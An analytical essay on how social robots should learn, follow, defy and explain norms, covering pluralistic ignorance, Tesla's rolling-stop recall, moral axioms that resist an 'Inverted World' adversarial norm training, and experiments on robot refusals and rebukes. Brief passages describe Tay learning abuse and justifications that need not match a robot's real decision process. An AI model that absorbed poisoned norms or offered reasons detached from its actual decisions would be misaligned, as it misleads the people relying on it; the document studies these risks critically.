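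Coggins and Steinert call norm-compliant robots a worthwhile project and do not want researchers to give up on it. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* (2023) offers some support, reporting that people in earlier experiments had a better impression of robots that follow social norms than of robots that don't. But people may also like a robot because it shares their prejudices.

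Each of the seven troubles counts in favour of explicit rules, codified theories or learned values only if those approaches avoid it.

### Whose norms the robot follows

Coggins and Steinert call the first problem norm bias. In their example, a Western European company asks people who know the service industry how a robot receptionist should behave. They mention that visitors should uncover their faces indoors, so the robot politely asks everyone to do so, including Muslim women who cover themselves for religious reasons. (Their example is the hijab, which leaves the face visible, so the problem is more likely to arise with a veil such as the niqab.) Nobody meant to insult these women, but the people the company consulted didn't think of them.

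The same people could have written the same mistake into an explicit rule. A robot with learned values would probably repeat it, because few veiled visitors would appear in its data. An ethical theory might do better. Kim and colleagues' autonomy test protects a woman's plan to enter with her face covered, but someone still has to tell the robot that the veil is not just outdoor clothing. Tanqueray and Larsson (2023), in *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting*, stress how much depends on the developers of social robots and call for more critical scholars in the field.

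A robot could instead adapt its manners to each visitor. In *What's appropriate?!*, Lena Fiedler of the Technical University of Berlin warns that this can reinforce stereotypes. Such a robot might address elderly women in German but assume that a person of colour speaks English.

The second problem is paternalism, which means deciding for other people what is good for them. Coggins and Steinert imagine a company that disapproves of swearing and builds a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. Users then have to avoid swearing, although swearing at a robot harms nobody. A medical robot that orders patients to lose weight without consulting them would be a more serious case. Both robots impose a norm on other people, whereas a robot that only avoids swearing itself interferes with nobody.

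Explicit rules are at least as prone to paternalism as norms are, since a designer or authority imposes them whether or not the community agrees. A utilitarian robot might also nag patients about their weight if it calculated that they would be better off thinner. The autonomy test guards against this because it requires informed consent. When a robot learns its values, users or raters supply the judgments, but a company still chooses whom to ask and what to ask.

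Letting users vote on the robot's norms would avoid paternalism but lead to the third problem, the tyranny of the majority. If 51% of users want a norm and 49% don't, nearly half of them will find the robot's behaviour inappropriate. The company could require an overwhelming majority, but this would tend to preserve what John Stuart Mill called "dead dogmas", popular ideas that people rarely question.

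A learned reward can hide this kind of disagreement. Under the formula for reward models given earlier, a 51–49 split gives the more popular behaviour a score only 0.04 higher than the alternative. A robot that always picks the highest score will still choose that behaviour every time, and the score doesn't show that almost half of the users objected. A norm-based design can do better than learned values here if it records how many people support each norm, because the robot could then look for a behaviour that both groups accept.

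Utilitarian calculation can also put the majority's interests ahead of a minority's, as when small delays for twenty people outweighed the comfort of one patient on a trolley. Explicit rules can protect a minority, as constitutional rights do, but only if the people who write them want to.

### Norms that people follow but do not want

A norm can survive even when most people in the group would prefer to drop it. One cause is pluralistic ignorance, which the psychologist Dale Miller describes in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) as a group being confidently mistaken about its own members' attitudes, feelings or private behaviour. Each person dislikes the norm but thinks the others support it, so they all keep quiet and keep following it.

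Student drinking is a well-studied example. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes a survey in which students picked which of five statements about drinking was closest to their own view. Almost two thirds chose the moderate statement that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements. But when the students picked the statement closest to the general attitude on campus, over 60% chose one of those two. Another study found that male students' private attitudes shifted over time toward what they wrongly believed the average student thought, so a mistaken belief about other people's attitudes can become partly true.

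Pluralistic ignorance has also helped to maintain racial segregation. Miller recounts a survey by Daniel Katz, published in 1931. Most white fraternity members said they did not personally object to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to exclude them because they believed other members objected. In the 1970s, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict segregation of neighbourhoods, which was by then a minority view.

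Isenberg and Brauer (2024) found a similar gap in attitudes to diversity in the United States. JBHE's *Study Finds Americans Are Underestimating the Country's Overall Support for Diversity* (2025) reports that in their first experiment, average support for 15 pro-diversity statements was 82%, while participants estimated other Americans' support at 55%. The true gap may be smaller, since some people probably exaggerate their support when a researcher asks.

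A robot that watched the fraternity vote would learn a norm of exclusion that most voters did not want. Asking people may not help either. In their experiments with pictured scenes, Malle and colleagues asked what one is supposed to do in each place. A student who hates heavy drinking could truthfully answer that one is supposed to drink at a party, because the question measures what people believe the norm is, which may differ from what they want it to be.

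A better approach would be to ask people anonymously what they think people should do and how many others they expect to agree. Suppose that 30% of the staff on a ward think junior nurses should never question a consultant in front of patients, but the staff guess, on average, that 80% think so. The gap is a sign of pluralistic ignorance, and a robot that recorded only the 80% would miss it.

Coggins and Steinert add that a robot following an unpopular norm makes the norm seem more popular than it is, and that people who dislike the norm may then feel more alone. This is plausible, because the most visible members of a group disproportionately influence what the group believes about itself. Miller mentions a vegetarian student residence where one conspicuous vegan helped give a false impression of how many residents supported strict eating rules. A robot that travels the corridors all day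 is also conspicuous. But Coggins and Steinert cite no experiment in which a robot had this effect, and people may well discount the example of a machine that has no opinions.

Inverse reinforcement learning would be especially vulnerable, because it would infer from the students' behaviour that they enjoy heavy drinking, and from the fraternity's votes that its members value exclusion. Private feedback on video clips is more likely to reflect people's real opinions, since they give it alone, with no one to impress. Someone writing rules, or a utilitarian adding up what people want, can take private opinions into account only after finding out what they are.

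In the fifth trouble, people openly reject a norm but keep following it out of habit. Coggins and Steinert call such norms "paths of least resistance", a phrase from the sociologist Allan Johnson. They imagine a company where almost everyone believes in treating men and women equally, but staff still listen less carefully to women in charge. When the company asks its staff to help design robots, they suggest a masculine voice for the robot that gives instructions and a feminine one for the robot that does communal tasks. The robots then reinforce a norm that the staff say they want to end.

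An explicit rule can avoid this because its author can start from what people say they believe instead of what they do. The company could simply require that every robot's voice be chosen at random. A robot with learned values would inherit the habit, especially if staff obeyed the masculine voice faster. Even a utilitarian robot might prefer that voice if its formula counted speed and left out the effect on women at the company. Coggins and Steinert admit that breaking the habit has a cost too, since some staff may resent instructions in a feminine voice and complain without noticing that this conflicts with their own principles. (A later section covers methods that choose norms by the values they serve.)

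### Norms that change

Norms can go out of date quickly. A robot receptionist that offered visitors its hand would have seemed polite before the COVID-19 pandemic. Within weeks of the outbreak, many Europeans had stopped shaking hands, and the gesture would have seemed careless. Change can also start with people who appear to be misbehaving. Twenty years before the pandemic, an office worker who dressed like Steve Jobs would have seemed to be breaking a norm, and it became clear only later that the norm was disappearing. A robot that sees someone break a norm can't tell immediately whether the person is misbehaving or the norm is changing.

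Suppose the robot estimates the share of visitors who shake hands and, after each greeting, moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward what just happened (1 for a handshake, 0 for none). The estimate starts at 0.95, and the robot stops offering its hand when it falls below 0.5. If the fraction is 0.01, the robot needs 64 greetings in a row without a handshake before it stops. If the fraction is 0.1, it needs only 7, but then a single group of seven visitors with different manners would make it drop a norm that everyone else still follows. No fraction suits both an epidemic and an ordinary week, so the robot needs some information about why people have stopped shaking hands.

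A robot that applies an ethical theory can use that information directly. Once its model includes infection, it can treat shaking hands as more harmful and stop before anyone else does. Explicit rules change only when an authority changes them, which can happen overnight or take years. Fiedler points out that existing regulations allow autonomous robots in traffic to make sounds only as warnings, so without a special permit a delivery robot may not say "hello".

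Learned values, and norms that engineers build into a reward, change only with new data and usually more training. AIhub describes a method that teaches an agent norms by penalising violations, but the agent must be retrained whenever the norms change. The method's developers have since designed a successor to address such limitations. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) notes that people's values change as well as their norms, so even a good match between the two will not last without systematic revision.

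The last problem is that robots themselves change norms. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot with a good nurse's bedside manner, which respects patients' privacy and speaks to them kindly. It can't adjust a dose of painkillers or deal with an emergency, so patients must learn what not to ask of it and nurses must learn not to leave it alone with a patient for too long. Even if it complies with every norm of bedside manner, the robot could eventually lead people to accept that a machine can provide care, an idea Coggins and Steinert think we have good reasons to reject.

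People on city streets already work to accommodate robots, as *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) points out. *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?* (Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) proposes cultivating a norm of helping delivery robots by letting people see others do it, and reports an online experiment that measured how such observations affect beliefs about norms. A norm of freeing stuck robots might benefit everyone on the pavement, but it would also give delivery companies free labour.

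Explicit rules, theories and learned values offer little protection, because much of the change comes from giving the job to a robot at all. A consequentialist robot could count the effect on norms, but it would first have to predict it. Coggins and Steinert think norm-compliant robots will almost certainly help to create new norms, which may be worse than the old ones. The first part is likely, but there is less evidence for the second. They cite reports that regular users of voice assistants can start to sound rude, and a 2019 YouGov survey in which more than half of users said they were rude to the devices. That survey doesn't show that the users were any ruder to people. (The next section describes experiments in which a robot's words weakened people's norms.)

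### Whether the other approaches do better

| Trouble | Explicit rules | Codified theories | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm biases | No, authors write in their own customs | Partly, if someone supplies facts about other groups | No, small groups are rare in the data |
| Paternalism | No, often worse | Only if the theory protects autonomy | Partly, but a company chooses whom to ask |
| Tyranny of the majority | Yes, if a rule protects the minority | Only if the theory limits what a majority may gain at a minority's expense | No, and the scores hide the disagreement |
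| Pluralistic ignorance | Only if the author knows people's private views | Only if the designer knows people's private views | Not from behaviour, partly from private feedback |
| Paths of least resistance | Yes, if the author starts from people's stated principles | Mostly, if the designer counts the long-term harm | No |
| Outdated norms | No, but an authority can change them overnight | Mostly, if the robot's facts are current | No, without new data |
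| Norm change caused by robots | No | Only if the robot can predict the change | No |

Learned values do worst in this comparison because they come from the same behaviour and opinions as the norms. Rules and theories do better on the problems of majorities and bad habits because the people who write them can reject what most people do, but this freedom also makes paternalism more likely. These judgments come from reasoning about examples, and nobody has compared the four kinds of robot on all seven problems.

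### The rolling stop

Driving is a useful test because common practice often differs from the law. Many drivers slow to walking pace at a stop sign and roll through if nobody is coming. In October 2020, Tesla introduced a feature that did the same in cars testing its "Full Self-Driving" software.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the feature. The car had to be approaching a junction where every road has a stop sign, at less than 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h). It had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or lower. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

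According to Motor Authority, driving past a stop sign without stopping is illegal in most states. Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January it decided to recall all 53,822 affected cars and disable the "rolling stop" feature through a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* calls the recall proactive, although it followed the two meetings with the regulator.

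Rolling stops are common, but drivers hardly demand them of each other, so on Malle's definition they are closer to something drivers permit than to a norm. A car that recorded only how common rolling stops are would learn to make them. If it also recorded how few drivers demand them, it could stop fully, as the law requires, without annoying many people.

The feature was an explicit rule, with a list of conditions and a permitted action. An engineer wrote down what many drivers do, and the result conflicted with the law. Explicit rules therefore don't keep a robot within the law unless they come from a source with legal authority.

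A utilitarian might defend the feature. Suppose a rolling stop saves 2 seconds, and a collision does as much harm as the loss of 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. Rolling is then worthwhile if it causes fewer than one extra collision in 5 million stops. A record without known crashes is weak evidence of this. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, it would take about 15 million rolling stops without a collision to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

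A car that had learned its values from recordings of human drivers would probably have rolled through stop signs too, and its engineers could not have fixed this by switching off one feature. Even in Tesla's case the problem returned a year later, when 362,758 cars were recalled and the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour included not coming to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023).

Rolling through an empty junction isn't obviously wrong, so the case does not show that common practice was bad and the law good. But only Tesla's customers could choose whether to enable the feature, even though pedestrians shared the risk. That is a good reason to leave the decision to lawmakers, who answer to pedestrians as well as drivers.

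### Why reformers need norms too

Arnold and Scheutz reply briefly to Coggins and Steinert and concede that the critique deserves a more thorough response. They point out that norms apply in any social space, whether or not a robot represents them. A delivery robot with no stored norms still blocks people or makes way for them, and people still judge it by their norms. This is true, but it doesn't show that a robot should comply with those norms. Even to avoid following a bad norm, a robot needs information about it.

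They also argue that people who want to change norms rely on other norms to do so. At the company where staff ignore women in charge, for example, a woman who complains relies on norms of hearing people out and not punishing them for complaining. A robot that ignored all norms could undermine these. But this argument defends only the norms that make reform possible, and the robot still has to tell them apart from those that need to change.

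The best argument made by proponents of norm-based robots is that leaving norms out would not prevent error, deception or bad intentions. Designers can misuse a system that has no norms just as easily, and its faults are harder to see. Stored norms are also easier to correct than a learned reward. For example, if a visitor objects to the robot receptionist's norm "ask visitors to uncover their faces", the company can delete it.

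Some pointless norms may be worth following. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated eight agents that learned to forage in a world where some behaviour was taboo, and they argue that "silly rules" can help a group to develop and maintain a beneficial social order. This might be a reason for a robot to respect a harmless custom, such as the way Oxford dons pass the port, but not a norm that harms people, since a group could presumably practise following norms with a harmless one.

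### Finding out what people privately think

Coggins and Steinert recommend co-design, in which the people who will live or work with a robot help design it. Focus groups could discuss whether people endorse a norm or follow it only because they think others expect it. Designers should make a particular effort to include marginalised people, whom a majority might otherwise outvote.

The research on student drinking offers some evidence that such discussions can work. At Princeton University, 452 first-year students joined one of two kinds of discussion in their residential groups. Some saw data on how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking and talked about why this happens. The others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. When Schroeder and Prentice followed up with some of the students four to six months later, those who had learned about the misperception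 reported drinking significantly less than the others. Further results suggested that they felt less bound by the drinking norm.

The students reported the amounts themselves, and all of them attended some discussion because university officials did not want to leave anyone out. The comparison therefore shows that one discussion worked better than another, but not how either compares with no discussion. A discussion may not always be necessary. In two studies with 723 participants, Isenberg and Brauer corrected people's misperceptions about diversity by showing them figures from national opinion polls.

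The order of the steps probably matters, because people who hide their views on the ward may also hide them in a focus group, which is public. The Princeton students saw survey results before they talked. A hospital could likewise collect opinions anonymously, show staff the results, and only then ask which norms the robot should follow. Fiedler is less hopeful about agreeing on one set of norms, since even participatory design would reflect some groups and exclude others. Co-design also can't help when people sincerely support a harmful norm.

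### Fixed limits on what a robot can learn

When people sincerely support a harmful norm, a robot needs a standard that its community cannot change, of the kind discussed earlier. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a machine that learns norms only from data can be right only by luck. The chatbot Tay, for example, learned abuse from Twitter users. It would have learned kindness from kinder users, but it would have had no better reason for behaving that way.

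Olson proposes giving such systems a few moral principles that no data can override. Conventions don't need to rest on these principles, since people's expectations are reason enough to do something like wear a suit to a meeting. But when someone tells the machine that a group of people deserves hatred, it should record that the person believes this, check the claim against its principles and reject it.

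Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a system of this kind. Four of its five principles prohibit harm, unfairness, hindering people's freedom and hindering their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others. The system also has a large store of ordinary facts, which it uses to infer that kicking a dog is a kind of harm. It therefore concludes that kicking a dog is impermissible, however often people have told it that kicking dogs is good.

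Olson and Forbus tested the system with cases from a questionnaire that psychologists use to study whether people distinguish morality from convention. One question is whether hitting someone would be acceptable if an authority allowed it. They trained the system on an "Inverted World" in which every evaluation was reversed, so that hitting people and eating with your fingers were both obligatory. A good system should reject the norm about hitting, which is a moral matter, but accept the one about eating with your fingers, which is a matter of convention.

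| | With the principles | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Inverted conventions learned | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The zero is unsurprising, because the version without principles had only false lessons to go on. The more impressive result is that the principles interfered with only one convention, the one about talking back to a teacher, which the system connected with harm. But the test somewhat favoured the system. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus labelled it to match their principles. They also added missing concepts to the store of facts by hand.

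The system was also much better at prohibitions than at obligations. It correctly judged all 27 cases that depended on a prohibition but only 1 of the 7 that depended on the duty to help. This is because a ban on all harm logically forbids every particular kind of harm, whereas a duty to help does not imply a duty to share, since you could help in some other way. The system therefore could not reject the lesson that one should not help an injured person. On a ward, a robot using this system might refuse to copy staff who treat some patients roughly, but it could learn to ignore patients whom staff ignore.

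Strict prohibitions can also conflict with duties. A surgeon who must cure a patient may have to cut them, which is a kind of harm. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions as a way of detecting moral dilemmas, which a system could then resolve by comparing degrees of harm. Until the system can make that comparison, it would be poorly suited to hospitals.

Olson also raises the objection that the principles are just statements from the machine's engineers, so relying on them only means giving engineers more weight than Twitter users. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society, but takes the objection seriously. Applying abstract principles also requires facts, and people disagree about the facts. Olson and Forbus want their system to reject the belief, which they attribute to Brahmans, that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms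 a soul in the afterlife. The system could still learn the rule against eating chicken as a convention. Both sides agree that harm is wrong, so the engineers' view of the afterlife settles the matter, which looks like norm bias again.

The engineers would have less discretion if the limits came from a public source. The guide *A/IS culture and context* recommends that designers identify the norms of each community where they deploy an autonomous system, but that they let universal human rights constrain which norms they build in. People have argued about human rights in public for decades, and a company cannot quietly rewrite them. Human rights would still not help with norms that are merely unwanted or out of date, such as student drinking customs or handshakes.

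### Robots that defy norms

Fixed limits stop a robot from joining in the worst behaviour, but Fiedler wants robots to go further. She argues that if a society systematically oppresses minorities, many of its widely accepted norms are oppressive, and robots should embody just behaviour instead of reflecting those norms. She encourages engineers to build robots that defy established norms, such as robots that are queer, counter-stereotypical or surprising.

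Fiedler acknowledges that an earlier version of her argument left open what makes a norm just. She now suggests two starting points. One is a framework by Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow that builds six values into a system's design: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. In the other, Zhu and colleagues draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and ask what a robot enables people to do or be, such as being healthier or more playful. Fiedler says that these approaches remain largely conceptual and that the question can have no final answer.

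Without an agreed answer, each designer decides which norms a robot should defy, and a designer with bad judgment can make it defy good ones. A company might, for example, sincerely believe that privacy norms are outdated. Fiedler's proposal therefore carries the same risk of paternalism as any rule that a designer imposes, though the risk varies with what the robot does. A robot that gives instructions in a feminine voice may surprise people, but it leaves them free to act as they like. On a ward where staff talk down to elderly patients, a robot can speak to those patients as adults without interfering with anyone. It would be more paternalistic for the robot to tell the staff to do the same.

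## How robots refuse, correct people and explain themselves

If a robot objects to the way staff speak to patients, or refuses a visitor's order, the people involved will want to know why. The robot can answer in two quite different ways, and people tend to call both explanations.

### Justification and explanation

An explanation, in the narrow sense, tells people how a decision came about. The delivery robot might report that its camera detected a trolley eight metres away, that its planner compared three options, and that pulling in to the wall scored highest. A justification gives a reason that other people can assess, such as "patients on trolleys go first here". A porter who disagrees can reply that the trolley was empty. If the robot says only that one option scored 15 and another 14, the porter can dispute only the arithmetic.

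An engineer repairing the robot needs the explanation, and the porter mostly needs the justification. The two also have to match, because a robot could give a good reason that played no part in its decision, and only someone who examined the computation would find out.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (2025) reports three experiments, with a total of 3,596 people, on robots that had to violate one norm to follow another. Justifications, which named the norms and values that the action upheld, reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even when people thought the robot had chosen wrongly. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the particular violation but still appreciate its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. The finding is encouraging for robots that give honest justifications,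 but a manufacturer could presumably also use well-chosen words to win back trust that its robot doesn't deserve.

A robot's stated reason also has to be one a robot could have. In a 2026 experiment co-written by Andrew Vonasch of the University of Canterbury, a human or a robot offered people a cookie and two dollars, and justified the offer by saying it had eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from the robot but not from the human. This made them suspect hidden drawbacks, trust the robot less and accept the offer less often. A delivery robot, for example, should probably not say it's hurrying because its shift is about to end.

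### What each kind of robot can cite

Suppose the lost visitor asks the robot why it moved to the wall instead of answering at once.

| What guides the robot | What it can say | How the visitor can object |
|---|---|---|
| Community norms | "People here make way for trolleys and expect me to" | The norm doesn't apply here, or people have stopped following it |
| Explicit rules | "The hospital's rules require me to move aside for a trolley" | The rule's condition wasn't met, or its author should change it |
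| A codified ethical theory | "Waiting would have harmed the patient more than it harmed you" | The principle is wrong, or the robot left something out |
| Learned values | "This option had the highest score" | Hardly at all, unless someone can name what the score measures |

The last row is part of the accountability argument against learned rewards. A company could add a program that states a plausible norm after each decision, but that norm would justify the decision without explaining how it was made.

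When a robot explains why it refused a request or corrected someone, citing a norm has an advantage over citing a rule because the listener may already accept the norm. But if the norm is a bad custom, the fact that people expect it is a poor defence.

### A question that sounds like agreement

A robot can seem willing to do something wrong just by asking a clarifying question. If someone says "bring me the cup" and there are two cups, a well-designed robot asks which one. Many robots ask such questions as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before any moral reasoning takes place. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, give the example of a robot told to punch Sean. If it asks whether the person means Sean McColl or Sean Bailey, it seems willing to punch at least one of them. Refusing later to punch Sean Bailey doesn't remove that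 impression.

They tested the effect with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 58. Everyone first watched a harmless conversation that established that an experiment was running on one of the computers. They then rated, from 1 (impermissible) to 7 (permissible), how permissible the robot would think it was to knock a computer over, and how permissible they themselves thought it was for the robot to do so. Next, half of them saw a person ask the robot to inspect "the computer", and half saw the person ask it to knock "the computer" over. In both videos the robot asked whether it should do this to the left computer or the right one. Everyone then answered the two questions again.

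Permissibility ratings rose more among people who had watched the "knock over" video, by about one standard deviation on each question. The Bayes factors were 331 for what people thought the robot believed and 310 for what they believed themselves, so the data were more than 300 times as likely if the videos had different effects as if they didn't. Earlier experiments with written dialogues had given similar results.

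The effect is large, but its cause is uncertain. The two groups heard different requests as well as different replies, so the request alone could have changed people's minds, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge. A third group that watched the robot refuse would have helped to settle this. Participants may also have changed their beliefs about the computers, concluding that they were unimportant, without weakening their norm against breaking things. The question was about what the robot may do, so the answers don't show whether anyone became more tolerant of people knocking computers over.

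In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) have the robot reason morally about each possible meaning of an ambiguous command before it replies, an approach worth adopting. If a visitor said "bring me her file" and two women were on the ward, the robot would first work out whether it may bring either file. If it may bring neither, it would have no reason to ask which one the visitor wanted.

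### Refusals with more than one reason

A robot often has two sufficient reasons to refuse a request: the request is wrong, and the robot can't carry it out. If the robot mentions only that it can't, it seems willing to do wrong, but if it mentions only the norm the request violates, it seems able to do what was asked. If it gives both reasons, the practical one may make the moral one sound less serious.

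Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked people which of a robot's refusals they preferred. In their videos, a small robot called Nao stands between two people, one of whom is asleep. The other tells it to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Pushing was easiest for the robot and throwing was nearly impossible. Each of 97 participants saw three of the nine combinations, watched four possible refusals of each request, and chose one.

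| What the refusal mentioned | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| Only that the request was wrong | 132 |
| That it was wrong and that the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| Neither | 20 |
| Only that the robot would probably fail | 13 |

People wanted the moral reason 89% of the time and split almost evenly over whether to add the practical one. Those against adding it thought the practical reason was irrelevant. One wrote that the robot's "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Some of those in favour thought that people would stop asking if they learned the robot couldn't do it.

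Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the action made a detectable difference to these choices. Hanson and colleagues advise designers to always include the norm and to include the practical reason selectively, but their results don't show when to do so. People in the experiment also had little need for the practical reason because they had already read what the robot could do. It would be more informative to a visitor who doesn't know that the delivery robot has no arms.

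### How harsh a refusal should be

It seems reasonable that a robot's rebuke should match the seriousness of the request. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, tested this with 31 students, using the linguistic theory of face. Face is the image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. Refusals and rebukes threaten face, and speakers soften the threat in several ways.

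Each student played Riley, who is building a circuit with a teammate called Sam and a robot. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot for Sam's payment code, asks it to take time off their score, invites it to agree that Sam is unqualified, or suggests a harmless prank. The robot replies in one of four styles. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment online with 200 people, who each watched four short videos. The table gives their average ratings. In the last column, 4 means the reply was as harsh as the request deserved, and lower numbers mean it was too polite.

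| Style | Part of the robot's reply | Effective (1–7) | Appropriate (1–7) | Match with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, that is absolutely wrong." | 5.17 | 5.76 | 3.75 |
| Formal and direct | "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.13 | 6.14 | 2.90 |
| Familiar and indirect | "aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 4.63 | 5.24 | 3.39 |
| Vague | "What a thing to say." | 4.05 | 5.14 | 3.35 |

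People rated both direct replies as more effective and more appropriate than both indirect ones. This may be because hints and familiarity sound false from a robot. But neither indirect reply contains a clear refusal, and one participant complained that the robot "didn't even give a yes or no". An indirect reply with a clear refusal might have been rated higher.

Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", in which the robot adjusts its harshness to the seriousness of the request but always speaks directly. The evidence is good for speaking directly but much weaker for adjusting harshness. If matching harshness to seriousness mattered, the blunt reply should have done best against the request for Sam's payment code, and gentler replies against the prank. The students' ratings of effectiveness and appropriateness did depend on the combination of request and reply, but in the larger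 experiment the data counted against such a pattern for effectiveness and were inconclusive for appropriateness. Mott and colleagues suggest that their four requests may not have covered a wide enough range of seriousness. A harsh reply to a trivial slip might well have annoyed people.

### Why proportionality is hard to compute

A robot has to judge an offence before it can match a rebuke to it. Malle and Scheutz give an example in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about 75% of people think she did so intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they have a reason for the theft. If she forgot to take the shirt off before she left the fitting room, she didn't mean to steal. A robot that saw only that Sharon walked out with the shirt would do better to ask her about it than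 to accuse her.

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, put the rest of the problem into a deliberately simple formula. The value of a rebuke is its moral benefit minus its social cost:

Σ (|Sₐ − Sᵢ| − |Sₐ − S_c|) − Σ (Iᵢ × F).

Both sums run over everyone present, including the offender. Sₐ is how serious the offence really is, Sᵢ is how serious person i thinks it is, and S_c is how serious the rebuke makes it sound. The first sum therefore measures how far the rebuke corrects people's views. F is the threat to the offender's face, and Iᵢ is how much the offender cares about looking good in front of person i.

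In an example with invented numbers, a nurse mocks a patient. The offence has a seriousness of 6, but the nurse rates it 2 and each colleague present rates it 5. A frank rebuke from the robot that conveys exactly 6 raises the nurse's rating by 4 points and each colleague's by 1. The nurse also loses 2 points of face in front of each colleague. With *n* colleagues present, the corrections minus the lost face come to 4 + *n* − 2*n*, or 4 − *n*. If saying nothing counts as 0, the robot speaks up in front of three colleagues and stays silent in front of five.

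This is a strange result, since more people would then see a robot let the mockery pass. The formula leaves out what they might infer from its silence. It also adds up embarrassment person by person, but Wen and Williams point out that ten more witnesses matter much more to someone already watched by two people than to someone watched by 102. Finally, it treats people as if they adopt whatever view the robot conveys, but a nurse who resents the robot may not.

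Different people in the room also need different treatment. Correcting the nurse is probably more important than correcting the colleagues, but any colleague who has made the same joke will be embarrassed too. The patient may be grateful, or may dislike having a machine speak for them and make them look helpless. The nurse's embarrassment isn't entirely bad, because some shame can help a person improve. But a robot that counted shame as a benefit might look for chances to humiliate people in public.

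The formula also takes the true seriousness of the offence as given, but communities disagree about how serious an offence is. Wen and Williams also worry that robots able to point out violations could become surveillance machines. In the online experiment by Mott and colleagues, about 20 of the 200 participants commented without prompting on what data the robot collected or who would receive it, and some wanted to know whether it would report Riley. A mild "we don't ask such things" is much more threatening if the robot also sends a recording to Riley's manager.

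### Duties that come from roles

Most of these refusals appeal to norms that apply to everyone. An alternative draws on Confucian role ethics, in which people's duties come from their relationships, such as parent and child. In this view, a good person meets the duties of their roles, reflects on them, and helps others do the same. For robots, the relationships might be supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, teammates, or friends.

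Wen, Han and Williams (2022), in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, built a system that stores duties as entries, each naming a situation, a relationship and an action that is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. For example, if Jesse is taking an exam and the robot is Jesse's teacher, the robot may not give Jesse the answers. When someone requests a forbidden action, the system finds the entries that forbid it and turns them into a refusal. It can refuse without giving a reason, cite a norm for the situation ("I should not give you the answer while you are taking an exam"), cite the role ("a good teacher should not give their student answers"), or cite both.

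In an online experiment, 120 people each watched four videos, with a different role and a different kind of refusal in each.

| Robot's role | What it refused to do | What increased trust in its reliability and capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Tell its supervisor to take out the rubbish | Citing the role, alone or with the situation |
| Teacher | Give a student an exam answer | Citing the situation, alone or with the role |
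| Teammate | Fetch a toolbox that a teammate was using | Citing either or both |
| Friend | Hide a meeting from a friend | No clear difference |

The results probably depend on which reason gave participants the information they lacked. "I'm in the workplace" doesn't explain why a robot can't pass on a request to Riley, but "Riley is my supervisor" does. Teachers often give students answers, so it's the exam that explains the refusal. Participants didn't know the roles before they watched, whereas people who work with a robot usually would. Citing both the role and the situation was never clearly worse than citing only one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving people the relevant facts than for either ethical theory.

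Wen and colleagues also noticed that a robot's reason for refusing can imply too much. A robot that says it won't give a student exam answers because it is the student's teacher implies that somebody else could give them. A robot that says it won't steal something because fetching it would be noisy during quiet hours implies that it would steal it outside those hours. They propose that a robot check, before speaking, what its reason would imply if the circumstances were different.

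The best argument for role ethics is that what people owe each other depends on their relationship. Buchtel, Ma and Guan (2019), in *Assessing the Similarity of Injunctive Norm Profiles across Different Social Roles*, found that what people ought to do varied with the relationship in both the United States and China, with some evidence of a larger effect in China. A role can also guide a robot where no norm exists yet. A ward may have no custom about what a delivery robot should do when a patient starts to cry, but staff could probably say what a good assistant would do. And role ethics gives a robot a better reason than enforcement for correcting people, since a good teammate helps others improve.

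A norm-based robot can have much of this too, because Malle and colleagues already count the robot's role as part of a norm's context. The disagreement is about whether the duty comes from the role or the role is only one of the circumstances in which a norm applies.

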